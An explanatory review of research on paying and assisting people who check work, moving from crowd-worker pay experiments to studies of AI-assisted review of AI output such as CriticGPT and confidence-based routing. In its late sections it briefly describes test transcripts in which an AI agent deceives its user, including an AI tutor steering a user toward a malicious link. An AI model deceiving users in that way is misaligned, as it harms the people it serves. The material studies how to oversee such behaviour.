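Some companies may settle for less careful work. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) study a firm that can't observe effort or pay a negative wage. To get careful work, the firm has to pay at least the worker's extra cost of being careful divided by the chance that careless work fails. If being careful costs the worker an extra $1, the wage has to be at least $5 when careless work fails one time in five and $100 when it fails one time in a hundred.

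Fahn and colleagues mainly consider AI that makes passable work easier without making excellent work much easier. This widens the gap in effort between the two, so motivating careful work costs the firm more. The firm may then switch to a "bad job" with low pay and low effort, which can leave both the firm and the worker worse off.

For example, suppose good work is worth $10 to the firm and careless work succeeds 80% of the time. Careful work costs the worker $1.50 in effort, careless work costs 50 cents, and the worker could gain $3.20 elsewhere. To get careful work, the firm must pay $5 for success, which leaves it with $5 and the worker with $3.50 after effort. Now suppose AI cuts the cost of careless work to 10 cents. The firm would have to pay $7 to get careful work, so it does better by accepting careless work for $3.30. Its profit falls to $4.70, and the worker's gain falls to $3.20.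 The firm would keep the AI out if it could, but Fahn and colleagues point out that employees often use chatbots without their employer's involvement.

### Keeping people able to check

Paying for effort helps only if the checker still knows how to find errors. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe an observational study of doctors who had begun to use AI during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI and 22.4% afterward. The drop may reflect a loss of skill, but a change in effort or in the mix of patients could also have caused it.

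One way to think about the loss is to compare how fast people learn with how fast they forget. Suppose people do a share h of cases themselves or with close involvement, and leave the rest to the AI. They learn at rate φ from the cases in which the AI fails, and their skill fades at rate γ on the cases they leave alone. Skill stays constant when φ × p × h = γ × (1 − h), which gives

h = γ / (φp + γ).

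*The Institutional Window* (2026) calls this the reliability paradox, because the required share rises as the AI improves. If φ is ten times γ, people have to stay involved in 33% of cases when the AI fails 20% of the time, and in 91% when it fails 1% of the time.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking correct output. If they learn a tenth as much from it as from diagnosing a failure, the required shares are 26% and 48%. Seeding errors might also lower the required shares. If diagnosing a seeded error teaches as much as diagnosing a real one, seeding 5% of items lowers the 91% to about 63%.

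Keeping workers' skill constant may not be worthwhile for a firm. In Singh and colleagues' model, workers are less productive than the AI when it works, so involving them reduces output today in return for skill the firm may need later. Involvement can be highest when the AI is moderately reliable, since workers don't need to prepare for failures if the AI never fails. Workers can also take their skill to another employer, which may reduce how much a firm is willing to invest in it.

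Gan and Gan model people who check work with the help of an automated tool that is sometimes unavailable. Human skill and the tool both provide evidence about whether an error is present. The better the tool, the less extra skill adds while the tool is working, so the organisation invests less in practice and training. They calculate the outcome for three tools after a long period without interruptions.

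| Quality of the tool | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected with the tool | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| High | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures are calculated from assumed values. People with no special training would detect 12.6% of errors in the same setting. The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from missed errors. Over the long run, including interruptions, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best tool and 15.0% with the worst. An organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps much less skill. With the medium tool, it detects 23% of errors at the start of an interruption, compared with 50% for an organisation that bears all the harm.

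A company that needs reliable checking during an interruption therefore has to set a minimum standard for it. In the model, requiring people to detect at least half of the errors at any time adds about 15% to costs with the best tool and nothing with the other two. Planning to retrain people when the tool fails is not enough, because training takes time. If skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to take effect, the company has to start with 1.37 times (1/0.9³) the skill it needs. The company can also accept more false alarms during the interruption. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases initial detection with the best tool from 21.5% to 50.6%.

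The conclusion that better tools weaken skill depends on tools being substitutes for people. Some tools instead make expert interpretation more valuable, and good training could replace the practice that automation takes away. Gan and Gan propose testing the conclusion by introducing a tool to teams in random order and measuring how well each team detects errors without it.

To maintain skill, they suggest a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests without the tool, and supervision for people returning after too little practice. American rules for nuclear reactor operators already include all three elements. Operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter and take an operating test every year. Those who miss the shift minimum must complete 40 supervised hours before they resume.

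Seeded errors can supply the cases for such tests when real errors are too rare. The tests also need correct items to measure false alarms. Even with 100 cases of each kind, the measure of skill is too rough to reveal the model's loss over a single period.

Encouraging practice without recording it is not enough. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so.

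## Pay experiments with crowd workers

The models of paid checking assume that people try harder when doing so earns them more. Mechanical Turk made this cheap to test, because researchers could offer hundreds of people different pay for the same job. Some early experiments found that money improved the work, and others found that it didn't. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from differences in how big the payments were, what workers thought they had to do to get them, and whether extra effort could improve the work.

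### More work, but not better work

In 2009 Mason and Watts ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk. In one, workers put images in the right order, and in the other they found words in a jumble of letters. Workers could do as many tasks as they liked, and their pay did not depend on quality. Higher pay led workers to do more tasks but did not improve the quality of their work.

Mason and Watts attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to judge an amount by the first figure one sees. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, describe a survey that workers filled in afterwards. Workers thought the task should have paid more than it did, and the more they had earned, the higher the figure they gave. The better-paid workers apparently felt no better treated, so they had no extra motivation. Yin, Chen and Sun also mention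 a simpler explanation, that someone paid a fixed amount per task earns the most by doing each one just well enough and moving on.

Mason and Watts found that how they paid workers affected the quality of the work more than how much they paid. A piece rate pays workers for each item they finish, while a quota pays them only once they finish a whole set. The quota produced better work for less money, perhaps because workers who gave up halfway through a set lost the pay for all of it.

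Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared fourteen incentive schemes, which were financial, social or mixed. Their workers did content analysis, answering set questions about what some material contains. Two schemes that involved other workers' answers improved accuracy, and no others did. Under one, workers risked a pay cut for disagreeing with the others. The other was the Bayesian truth serum. In a later replication by Schoenegger and Verheyen, *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, it did not change people's answers to opinion questions.

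Simply paying a bonus for correct answers made no clear difference, but Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) point out in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that the bonus was only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent payment.

Yin, Chen and Sun tested bonuses much larger than the base pay. Each worker did two tasks of the same kind, with a base payment of 1 cent per task and a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for reaching a target. To earn the bonus, some workers had to make more than 400 correct clicks in three minutes on a button that kept changing position. Others had to find all five differences between two pictures. Each group had 100 workers. When the bonus was the same for both tasks, workers offered 32 cents did no better than those offered 4 cents.

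Changing the bonus between the two tasks did affect performance. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 cents to 32 improved by 0.30 differences more than workers who had 4 cents both times. Those whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 did worse than that same group by 0.62 differences. This also fits anchoring, since the first bonus may set people's idea of fair pay. A company that starts a project with generous bonuses and then cuts them might get worse work than if it had offered the lower amount all along. The analysis excluded people who could not say afterwards whether the bonus had gone up or down, so the result applies to workers who noticed the change.

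### Twenty planted typos

Ho and colleagues studied when performance-based pay helps. They planted 20 common spelling mistakes in articles of 500 to 700 words, and 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers each proofread one article. For every mistake, the worker entered the line number, the misspelled word and the correct spelling. All workers accepted the job for 50 cents before learning of any further terms, which the researchers assigned at random.

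The experiment combined two kinds of base payment with three kinds of bonus, making six pay schemes. The base payment was either the normal kind, which a requester can withhold by rejecting the work, or guaranteed for anybody who found at least one typo. Finding one was easy because the first typo came before line 3. Workers also got either no bonus, a $1 bonus whatever they did, or a $1 bonus if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found.

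With the normal base payment, the performance bonus and the unconditional bonus each raised the number of typos found by 1.3 on average. Workers earned $1.50 each with the unconditional bonus and an average of 97 cents with the performance bonus, which only about half of them got. Each extra typo found therefore cost about 77 cents with the unconditional bonus and 36 cents with the performance bonus. The researchers did not test the obvious alternative of hiring a second proofreader for 50 cents.

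Taken alone, this is fairly weak evidence that either bonus works. The p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce such a difference, were 0.036 and 0.042 after correction for six comparisons. But the researchers tested only for effects in the direction they expected. Testing for effects in either direction would roughly double both p-values, putting them above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The case for performance-based pay is stronger because Ho and colleagues found similar gains in later experiments with new workers.

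### Why a fixed payment can act like a bonus

Guaranteeing the base payment made the work worse. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos. Ho and colleagues argue that ordinary payments on Mechanical Turk are already partly performance-based, even when the requester sets no standard. Workers know that a requester can reject poor work, which costs them the payment and lowers the approval rating that other requesters look at. They guess how good the work has to be and aim for that. With a guarantee, they know they can safely do much less.

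Ho and colleagues call this implicit performance-based pay, and they add it to the usual principal-agent model. A worker chooses the quality q that gives the highest value of

p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q),

where p is the base payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own beliefs about the chance of getting each payment, and they may be wrong.

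Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker can either skim the article or read it carefully. The worker thinks the requester would accept careful work 95% of the time and skimmed work 75% of the time. If the task pays 50 cents, careful reading is worth an extra 0.2 × 50, or 10 cents. The worker also thinks careful reading raises the chance of earning a performance bonus from 30% to 60%, so a $1 bonus adds another 30 cents. People differ in how much they mind the effort, so a larger gain should persuade more of them to read carefully.

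| Pay | Gain from being careful in the example | Typos found in the experiment, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 10 cents | – |
| 50 cents guaranteed | 0 | 1.5 fewer |
| 50 cents, plus $1 for everyone | 30 cents | 1.3 more |
| 50 cents guaranteed, plus $1 for everyone | 0 | About the same |
| 50 cents, plus $1 for good performance | 40 cents | 1.3 more |
| 50 cents guaranteed, plus $1 for good performance | 30 cents | No significant difference from the row above |

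Under the model, simply paying more can improve quality because workers have more to lose if the requester rejects their work. In the standard model, the base payment is certain, so raising it gives workers no reason to work harder.

It doesn't explain the fourth row, though. Workers who had both the guarantee and the unconditional dollar had nothing to gain from being careful, yet they found about 1.5 more typos than workers who had only the guarantee. Perhaps they did not fully believe the guarantee, or perhaps they wanted to do good work for someone who paid them well.

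Ho and colleagues tested part of this second idea in another experiment. They randomly assigned 800 workers to four pay schemes for a task in which they judged whether the pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. Workers who knew from the start that they would get $1.50 did about as well as those who expected 50 cents and then learned of an extra dollar. Both groups did better than workers who got only 50 cents. So the surprise made no difference, although gratitude for good pay in general might still matter. Workers who got 50 cents plus a $1 bonus for judging 80% of the pairs correctly did best, even though many of them could expect to earn less than $1.50.

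Implicit performance-based pay may also be why Mason and Watts found no effect on quality. According to Ho and colleagues, earlier experiments either used tasks so easy that people did well for very little money, or gave extra instructions that may have fixed people's idea of what counted as acceptable work. In either case, higher pay would not have changed how much work people thought they had to do. Also, the proofreaders could do the job only once, so they couldn't earn more by rushing to the next article.

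### How big the bonus should be, and what should earn it

In another proofreading experiment, Ho and colleagues varied the bonus for finding 75% of the typos. A 5-cent bonus made little or no difference, but bonuses of 50 cents and $1 helped. On average, each extra dollar of bonus was associated with 1.4 more typos found, though most of the improvement came before the bonus reached its highest level.

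In the example above, a 5-cent bonus would make careful reading worth only 1.5 cents more. Very small bonuses can even make performance worse. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered questions from IQ tests. Students who got a tiny payment for each right answer did worse than students who got no such payment, possibly because the money made them care less about doing well for its own sake.

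This helps reconcile the earlier results. Shaw, Horton and Chen's 3-cent bonus on a 30-cent base is the same proportion as 5 cents on a 50-cent base, so it may have been too small to matter. Yin, Chen and Sun's smallest bonus was four times the base pay. Ho and colleagues suggest that this was already enough to get people's full effort, leaving nothing for a larger bonus to add. Yin, Chen and Sun had no group without a bonus, so they could not have detected an effect that all four bonuses shared.

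However, this explanation works only if people judge a bonus relative to the base payment. In cash terms, the 4 cents that supposedly got workers' full effort was less than the 5 cents that had no effect on the proofreaders. It may also be that none of Yin, Chen and Sun's bonuses was worth much effort. Ho and colleagues always used a 50-cent base, so their experiments can't show which explanation is right.

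The target also matters. Ho and colleagues offered the $1 bonus for finding at least 25%, 75% or 100% of the typos that other workers found. Workers with the 25% and 75% targets found 1.1 and 1.2 more typos, respectively, than workers with no bonus, though the gain at 25% could more easily be due to chance. The 100% target gave no clear improvement, and some workers may have given up because it looked impossible.

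Another group had to find at least five typos to earn the bonus. The article had 20 typos, so this was about the same standard as 25%, but the group found 1.9 fewer typos than the 25% group and about 0.8 fewer than workers with no bonus. Workers didn't know how many typos there were, so "25%" may have sounded like more than five. A bonus can be wasted if workers are told exactly how little they have to do to earn it.

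### When trying harder does not help

For a bonus to help, the task must also be one where more effort produces better work. Ho and colleagues took this idea from Camerer and Hogarth's review of 74 laboratory studies, in which performance-based pay helped on such tasks, including clerical work and remembering things. To test it with crowd workers, they offered performance bonuses on two more tasks, but the bonuses made no clear difference on either.

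In the first experiment, 220 workers copied out two passages of handwriting, and some could earn a $1 bonus for getting 90% of the words right. Workers without the bonus got 95.2% right, leaving little room for improvement. On the harder passage, the bonus group scored 93.5% and the others 92.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the second experiment, 400 workers transcribed short recordings of people with strong accents. Accuracy without a bonus was only 75.4%, which left room for improvement, but none of the three performance bonuses raised it. For over 80% of the words, the share of workers who got the word right was within five percentage points of the no-bonus group's share. The workers had probably reached the limit of what they could make out.

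Ho and colleagues propose a test that an organiser can run before offering a bonus. A small group does the task for a fixed payment, and the organiser checks whether people who took longer produced better results. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found in the proofreading task and 0.17 more correct answers in the picture task. In the two transcription tasks, slower workers did no better than faster ones. The test correctly indicated whether a bonus would help on all four tasks, but four tasks are too few to judge it with much confidence.

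The test can also mislead, because time is only a rough measure of effort. Someone who struggles with an accent may play a recording five times and still do badly, while someone who knows the accent gets it right the first time. Slow workers would then look no better than fast ones, even if replaying helped everybody. Extra time could also appear to help when it doesn't, if good proofreaders happen to enjoy the job and take their time. An organiser could get firmer evidence by asking a random half of the group to go through the material twice.

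### A bonus and clear rules

The closest recent test is in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023), which used a task like those used to train image-recognition systems. On Prolific, 307 people looked at 100 photographs of building entrances and said whether each was barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair. Everyone got £4.50, and about half could earn another £3 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

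The researchers also varied the instructions. One group got only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help. A second group got detailed rules, for example that a doorstep of up to 2 cm is acceptable and that a ramp needs a handrail. A third group got an incomplete version of the rules.

The bonus made little difference. People who could earn it averaged 80.1% accuracy, and the rest averaged 78.2%. The instructions mattered much more. People given the full rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for those given the incomplete rules and 74.9% for those given the general standard. The full rules slowed people down a little, from 2.56 to 2.95 seconds per photograph.

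Part of the gap came from the scoring, because one of the researchers had used the full rules to decide which answers were correct. People with the general standard lost marks for accepting a ramp without a handrail, although nobody had told them it needed one. But this also happens in real labelling projects when the organiser has a definite idea of the right answer and does not write it down.

The bonus had a statistically significant effect only among people with the full rules, whose accuracy reached 86.7% with it. This fits the idea that bonuses help more when extra effort can improve accuracy, since looking harder at a photograph can reveal a missing handrail but not whether the handrail matters. But the evidence is weak, because accuracy tended to be higher with the bonus under all three kinds of instruction and each group had only about 50 people. The bonus may have worked equally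 well in all of them.

### Volunteers and paid workers on Planet Hunters

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared paid workers with volunteers from Planet Hunters, a project in which people search graphs of a star's brightness for the slight dips that occur when a planet passes in front of the star. Mao and colleagues gave workers on Mechanical Turk 1,000 graphs that volunteers had already examined, 250 of which contained artificial dips.

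The researchers paid workers per graph, per minute, or per dip they marked. None of the payments depended on accuracy. In a trial run, they set rates that would have earned someone who worked like a volunteer $4.80 an hour. But workers paid per dip worked faster and marked more dips than volunteers did, and earned almost $11 an hour. The researchers then lowered the per-dip and per-graph rates and ran the main experiment with 356 new workers.

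| Group | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Marks that were correct | Dips found | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 50 | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% | – |
| Paid per mark | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% | $4.80 |
| Paid per graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% | $5.58 |
| Paid per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% | $4.80 |

Workers did more of whatever earned them money. Those paid per graph were the fastest and missed the most dips. Those paid per mark made about 40% more marks than those paid per minute, but found slightly fewer of the real dips. They may still have been honest, since a faint dip is hard to tell from noise and a small reward may be enough to make a worker mark an unclear case. Workers paid per minute took the longest of the three paid groups and were the most accurate.

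Volunteers did about as well as paid workers overall. They were better than most of the paid groups on the hardest graphs and worse than some on the easiest. This comparison is less reliable than the one between pay schemes, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to volunteer. The volunteers also used a different version of the website, with extra questions that may account for some of their time.

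The paid workers' reasons for stopping gave further evidence of implicit performance-based pay. Many told Mao and colleagues that they were worried about the quality of their work. Some feared that the researchers would reject it, and others did not want to supply bad data. The fear of rejection that made proofreaders more careful can therefore also make people do less work, especially when they can't tell whether they are doing it right.

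### From typos to AI output

Looking for planted typos is very similar to checking AI output for seeded errors, so a company could run Ho and colleagues' test on its own checkers before it offers a bonus. If checkers who spend longer on a legal summary find no more of the seeded errors, the company probably needs better instructions or checkers who know more law.

The Planet Hunters results are a reason not to pay checkers for each error they report. When it is unclear whether something is an error, checkers paid this way will probably raise more false alarms, which the company would again need to penalize.

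Errors were also unusually common in the proofreading experiments. The texts had 20 typos in 500 to 700 words, or one every 25 to 35 words, so a careful reader was regularly encouraged by finding one. A checker who reads 100 correct answers for every wrong one gets much less of this encouragement.

*Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* points out that the studies in which pay improved quality all relied on an objective way to review the work. There is often no objective way to review the work of raters who compare chatbot answers.

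The jobs were also short. The picture task took about nine minutes on average, and people did it once. These experiments don't show whether a bonus would still work after three months of checking, when people have got used to it. Most of the workers were on Mechanical Turk, where a requester could refuse to pay for a finished task. A contractor paid by the hour may worry less about one bad answer and more about losing the whole project.

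Finally, the workers had no AI to help or mislead them. Unlike a proofreader, who sees only the text, someone checking a chatbot may also see a confident explanation of why its answer is right. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI. Bonuses appear in 52 of them, but only 12 discuss the incentives' possible effects, and very few deliberately varied the payments. One of those few found that rewards affected over-reliance, while another found that raising the stakes did not change how much people trusted a model. The studies used different tasks and measures, and rarely explained how the size of the bonus was chosen.

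## Experiments on AI assistance for people who check AI answers

When a bonus does not make checkers more accurate, a company can use AI to help them. With assistance, the checker sees AI output about the item, such as a list of possible mistakes or quotes from relevant web pages. With routing, the company accepts the AI's judgement on some items and asks people about the rest. Both methods depend on people and AI getting different items wrong. Experiments have found many items that only one of them gets wrong, but assisted checkers often repeat the AI's mistakes, and it is hard to predict which items people will judge better than the AI.

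### CriticGPT: bugs caught and bugs invented

CriticGPT, an early attempt at assistance, was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe each one. They asked the contractors to choose bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts.

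CriticGPT caught many more of these seeded errors than contractors did when they reviewed the code unaided. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they made fewer comments than CriticGPT, and some did not know the Python libraries involved.

The researchers tested assistance on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. Some contractors started from a critique written by CriticGPT. They often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. Other contractors, who didn't know where the critiques came from, rated the assisted ones much more complete than those of unaided contractors and preferred them 60% of the time.

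CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. The more points a critique makes, the more likely it is to include both a particular real bug and an invented one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques of each piece of code and picking the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised.

A higher k gives longer critiques, which include more real bugs but also more invented ones. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as complete as CriticGPT's own. Their critiques had fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working without it. The researchers did not train a model on the results, so nobody knows which balance between finding real bugs and avoiding invented ones is best for training.

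Researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without critiques, a second rater did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison exaggerates how much critiques help raters, because the first group included only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

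Results were less encouraging on a task with a definite right answer. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem would pass its tests, and critiques from an early AI critic made no significant difference.

One version of CriticGPT, trained mostly on planted bugs, learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among those bugs. Human checkers who are given seeded errors could learn to do the same.

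### Routing fact-checks by confidence

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured whether AI help makes the final judgement more accurate. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

The researchers also trained an AI checker. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for each, selects quotes as evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence is the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict, so if 30 out of 40 runs agree, it is 75%. The confidence was fairly well calibrated, so verdicts with 75% confidence were right about 75% of the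 time.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while the majority answer from ordinary Prolific raters was right on 80.6%. Routing combined the AI's and the raters' answers in three steps.

1. The AI checks every sentence.
2. If its confidence is above 62%, its verdict stands.
3. If its confidence is 62% or lower, the majority answer of the human raters replaces it.

The third step applied to 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. The middle row of this table follows from the other two.

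| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Majority of raters right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The AI got about 1,513 of the high-confidence sentences right, and the raters got about 200 of the others right, for a total of 1,713 out of 1,918, or 89.3%. The AI alone got 1,682 right, so routing the others to raters added about 30 correct answers. Routing helped because people's accuracy fell much less than the AI's on the sentences the AI was unsure about.

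Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so it might work less well on new ones. A range of other thresholds below 74% also did better than the AI alone, so the improvement is less likely to be due only to a lucky choice of threshold.

### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

The AI was less accurate than the raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences, so showing them its output could easily have made them less accurate. To test this, the researchers showed nine groups of raters different parts of the AI's output and gave a tenth group no help. Each group had about 72 people.

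| What raters saw | Raters right when the AI was right | Raters right when the AI was wrong | Raters right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

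These figures are for individual raters, not majorities. The 45% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row.

Only the search results with selected quotes clearly raised overall accuracy. Raters who saw them did better when the AI's verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. The quotes came word for word from web pages, so they could still help when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

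Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped raters most when the AI was right, but it caused severe over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, raters would have judged 61.5% of cases correctly on their own, but with this assistance they got fewer than half right. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. The effect of a verdict alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

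All the raters who saw the AI's output also saw warnings that it could be misleading. The AI's verdict was wrong on about four in ten of the sentences they checked, so the experiment does not show how alert people stay when errors are rare. Raters who saw opposing arguments did not over-rely on the AI, but the arguments did not help them either. The arguments were twice as long as the next longest form of assistance, and many raters may have ignored them.

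The best form of help depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with no help, showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. If raters reacted the same way to the high-confidence sentences, where the AI was right 92% of the time, this help would make them about 12 points more accurate, but the AI alone would be at least as accurate. A company that tests assistance on all its items may therefore choose a form that makes raters less accurate on the few items it sends them.

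Paying raters for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance. In a further test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong.

### When raters gain experience

The researchers then collected enough ratings with quotes to take a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%, two percentage points higher than routing with unaided raters.

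Practice may account for some of those two points, because people who had taken part in earlier rounds could do so again. Without help, individual raters from the same pool got 82.7% of all the sentences right in a later wave, up from 75.1% in the first. The change in majority accuracy is less clear. It was 85.8% in the later wave, but the paper gives two figures for the first wave, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix.

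With these practised raters, AI help no longer improved the result.

| What the practised raters saw | Accuracy of the whole system with routing |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 90.5% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| All of these and the AI's confidence | 88.9% |

The fullest assistance also lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still worked, since the figure in every row is higher than the 87.7% that the AI achieved alone. But a company that tests an assistant only on new raters could keep using it long after it has started to do harm.

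### Routing on other kinds of question

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried routing and assistance on a wider range of work. Their 1,886 questions came from nine sources and included science problems, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI agent might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and 420 people from Prolific answered them too. After leaving out one source on which the AI was almost always right, the researchers used 634 questions to set the routing rules and the other 952 to test them.

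On those 952 questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of raters 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone. That is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance. The rules kept the AI's answer on at least 93% of the questions.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. If a perfect router had sent people exactly those questions, accuracy would have risen to about 78%. But the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception transcripts, Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring confidence, and none separated right answers from wrong ones appreciably better than chance. In one set of these transcripts, the AI was highly confident even though about 40% of its answers were wrong.

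A larger study found more potential for combining human and AI judgments, but no greater benefit in practice. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) chose 3,957 items on which both people and AI often fail, including deceptive conversations and unsafe plans for AI agents to carry out. The majority answer of three raters was right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The raters' majority was right where the model was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so accuracy would have reached 78.0% if each item had gone to whichever would judge it correctly.

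The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers. On average, routing scored 0.3 points lower than using only the AI or only the raters, whichever was better, even when the researchers picked the best routing rule for each combination in hindsight.

A perfect router would still have gained more from a group of people than from a second AI model, because the raters' errors were less correlated with a model's errors. That correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

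### Showing raters several candidate answers

One way to discourage people from copying the AI is to show them more than one possible answer. Xu and colleagues did this for questions where the AI had low confidence. Raters saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own answer.

On the 122 low-confidence questions in the test set, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. The clearest improvement was on questions where the AI's main answer was right, with raters' accuracy rising from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where the AI's main answer was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. Raters also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

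The raters' accuracy did not fall when the AI was wrong, so on average they did not over-rely on it in the strict sense, but they did on particular questions. On 15 of the study's 191 low-confidence questions, the majority of unaided raters was right, but the majority of raters who had seen two wrong suggestions was not. Some of these questions needed patient work, such as evaluating a long logical expression, and the suggestions may have led people to skip it.

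Shi and colleagues showed three candidates in random order and hid the AI's confidence, so that raters could not tell which answer it ranked highest. AI help still lowered the majority's accuracy on items that Sonnet got wrong, from 36.7% to 20.6%. On a set of tests for lying, raters who chose one of the listed answers picked the correct one only 11% of the time when the AI had ranked a wrong answer above it. Evidently, a wrong answer can attract people because it is plausible, even if they don't know that the AI ranked it highest.

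Raters corrected far fewer of the AI's errors but did better on items the AI got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would miss the drop in corrected errors. This comparison is weaker evidence than the DeepMind experiment because Shi and colleagues ran each form of assistance as a separate study and cannot show that they assigned people to them at random.

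Assistance has done better in legal work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers people checking the legal requirements for default judgments, which courts can issue when someone does not respond to a lawsuit. The AI alone was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement. Assisted reviewers followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and its advice made them more accurate overall. On most requirements, they did better than the AI alone.

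### Splitting questions into subtasks

Another approach is to ask people only about the parts of a question on which the AI has low confidence. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, about nine on average, and answer them. People answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. GPT-5-mini then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

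| Low-confidence questions | Number | AI alone right | Unaided majority right | Right with subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up | 20 | 30% | 45% | 55% |
| Long stories | 16 | 63% | 38% | 63% |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 26% | 28% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 33% | 50% | 8% |
| Spotting deception | 17 | 82% | 53% | 0% |
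| All | 122 | 38% | 35% | 30% |

The groups are small, and the 18% on academic questions represents only two right answers. Still, the method seems to suit questions that consist of independent steps. For example, to find a politician who joined a council in the same year as two other events, a person can look up each event separately. On the long stories, people answered fewer than 1% of the subtasks, so the improvement over the unaided raters came almost entirely from the AI.

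The method failed completely on deception because the subtasks left out the actual question. In one transcript, an AI tutor chatted about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned this transcript into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and ground cover, none of which covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

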